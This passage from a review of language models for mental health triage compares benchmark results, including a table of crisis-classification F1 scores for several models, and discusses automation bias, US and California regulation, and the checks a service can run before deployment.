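Saha, Naznin and colleagues (2026), in *DocTalkBN*, avoided part of this problem by basing their labels on what a doctor recommended. They used 1,515 calls to medical programmes on Bangladeshi television and gave the models only the patient's account. The best macro-F1 was 0.463, from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with a zero-shot prompt. Only 44 of the calls were urgent. If the researchers scored the models on the 10% of calls they set aside for testing, the test included about four urgent calls, too few to show whether a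 model recognises emergencies.

### Messages from people in crisis

*TRUSTMH-BENCH* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on a task closer to mental health triage, in which they sorted messages into six kinds of crisis or "no crisis". The table gives F1 scores for four of the general models. The number of messages in each category is worked out from average scores the researchers published for a second task on the same dataset.

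| Kind of crisis | Messages | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | 96 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| Self-harm | 96 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Anxiety crisis | 96 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Substance abuse or withdrawal | 77 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Violent thoughts | 21 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Risk-taking | 19 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
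| **Macro-F1, with "no crisis"** | | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Most models often labelled violent thoughts as "no crisis". In a triage system, that mistake could leave a dangerous message unread. The scores for violent thoughts and risk-taking are less certain than the others because they are based on about 20 messages each, yet they are two of the seven scores in the macro average.

GPT-4o mini's lead is surprisingly large for a small model from 2024. Before choosing it for this task, a service would want to know how the dataset got its labels, because labels from a related model would favour it. Its lead disappeared when the models had to reply to the person in crisis. GPT-4.1 rated the replies from 1 to 5, and GPT-5.1 averaged 4.54 against 3.86 for GPT-4o mini. A service that wants a chatbot to both sort and answer messages would have to test the two abilities separately.

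The benchmark also tests models on suicide risk, using a five-level scale. As with the Reddit posts described earlier, models detected risk much better than they graded it. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded it best, with a macro-F1 of 0.57, compared with an F1 of 0.81 for telling risk from no risk. *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* likewise concludes that models can detect risk but that their severity judgements need careful calibration.

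### Little evidence from working services

All of these tests used existing text, so none shows what happens when a clinic acts on a model's answers. Leung and colleagues searched the literature up to March 2026 and reviewed 66 studies of general language models in mental health care. Only seven were prospective, and some of those were controlled research interviews rather than use in real services. Another 37 used written or simulated cases. Bleuze and colleagues also found a lack of studies validating the clinical usefulness of such models.

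Referral is hard to imitate with written cases. According to *AI assisted triage of UK patients in mental health care services*, a British mental health team reviews each referral from a general practitioner alongside the patient's existing record and discusses it in a meeting. These records are often long, so a summary or a suggested priority appeals to a team with too little time. A model reading only the referral letter would be doing a different task from the team. *The use of artificial intelligence models for interpretation and triage*, the protocol for a review of such systems, treats a model's performance as specific to each clinical pathway and level of urgency.

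A wrong label can still affect the diagnosis when a clinician checks it, because people tend to accept a computer's suggestion even when it is wrong (automation bias). A clinician who sees "no depression" before reading the notes may ask fewer questions about mood. A fair trial would compare clinicians who see the model's answer with clinicians who don't, and include enough cases the model gets wrong to measure how often each group diagnoses them correctly.

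### Rules in the United States

The intended use also affects which rules apply. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally regulates software intended to diagnose a disease as a medical device. The FDA had not authorised any generative AI devices for mental health when its digital health advisers met to discuss them in November 2025.

A 2016 law exempts some software that supports health professionals. One condition is that the professionals can review the basis for each recommendation themselves, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. The FDA explains how it interprets the exemption in its guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026. A bare "Prediction: Yes", as in the first interview study, would probably fail that condition because it gives no reasons to review. A chatbot that tells members of the public their diagnosis can't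 use the exemption, because the exemption covers only recommendations to professionals.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, which hold humanlike conversations and can meet a user's social needs. Operators must have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, they must also report the number of these referrals to the state each year. That number won't show how many suicidal users the chatbot failed to recognise, and the law sets no minimum recall. The law wouldn't cover a program that only sorts referral letters, because such a program is not a companion chatbot.

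### Checks before use

A service should start by measuring how common each disorder or urgency level is among its own patients, by assessing a random sample of everyone who makes contact, including people the model clears. If the first clinic assessed only the 72 people GPT-4.1 Mini flagged, it would find 41 people with depression but not the 105 the model missed. Assessing a random 100 of the people the model cleared would find about 11 of those missed cases.

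The same sample gives the recall for each class, but a precise estimate requires many people. If the true recall is 0.85, the service needs about 49 cases to estimate it to within 10 percentage points. To find that many, it would have to assess about 340 people at 14.6% prevalence, or about 980 at 5%. For an emergency that accounts for 1% of messages, it would have to review about 4,900 messages. Searching for likely emergencies by keyword would reduce that number, but the search could miss the indirectly worded messages that models are also most likely to misclassify.

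The same test should also measure coverage, the share of people for whom the model gives a usable answer. If that share were only 68.4%, as it was for GPT-OSS on the social media posts, staff would have to read the other 316 of every 1,000 cases themselves. They could not safely rely on agreement between two models instead, because when pairs of models in Zhou and Li's test agreed that a message was urgent, they were right only about a quarter of the time.

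Results for each patient group should include recall as well as accuracy. In their later paper, Zhu and colleagues reported that GPT-5 Mini's accuracy for anxiety was 0.69 among white participants and 0.56 among other participants, while GPT-4.1 Mini scored 0.71 in both groups. Readers can't tell from those figures whether either model missed more cases in one group. GPT-4.1 Mini's highest accuracy for depression, 0.93, was among people aged 65 or over, but that group had only 40 people. If three of them were depressed, answering "no" for everyone would also have scored 0.93.

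The service can run all these checks with the model in the background while staff handle patients as usual. If the model then goes into use, every patient needs a way to reach a person, however the model classifies their messages. Someone should be responsible for reading urgent alerts at night and at weekends, and for handling messages that the model refuses to classify. Because companies replace API models, sometimes at short notice, the service should keep its labelled sample and repeat the test whenever the model or the prompt changes.
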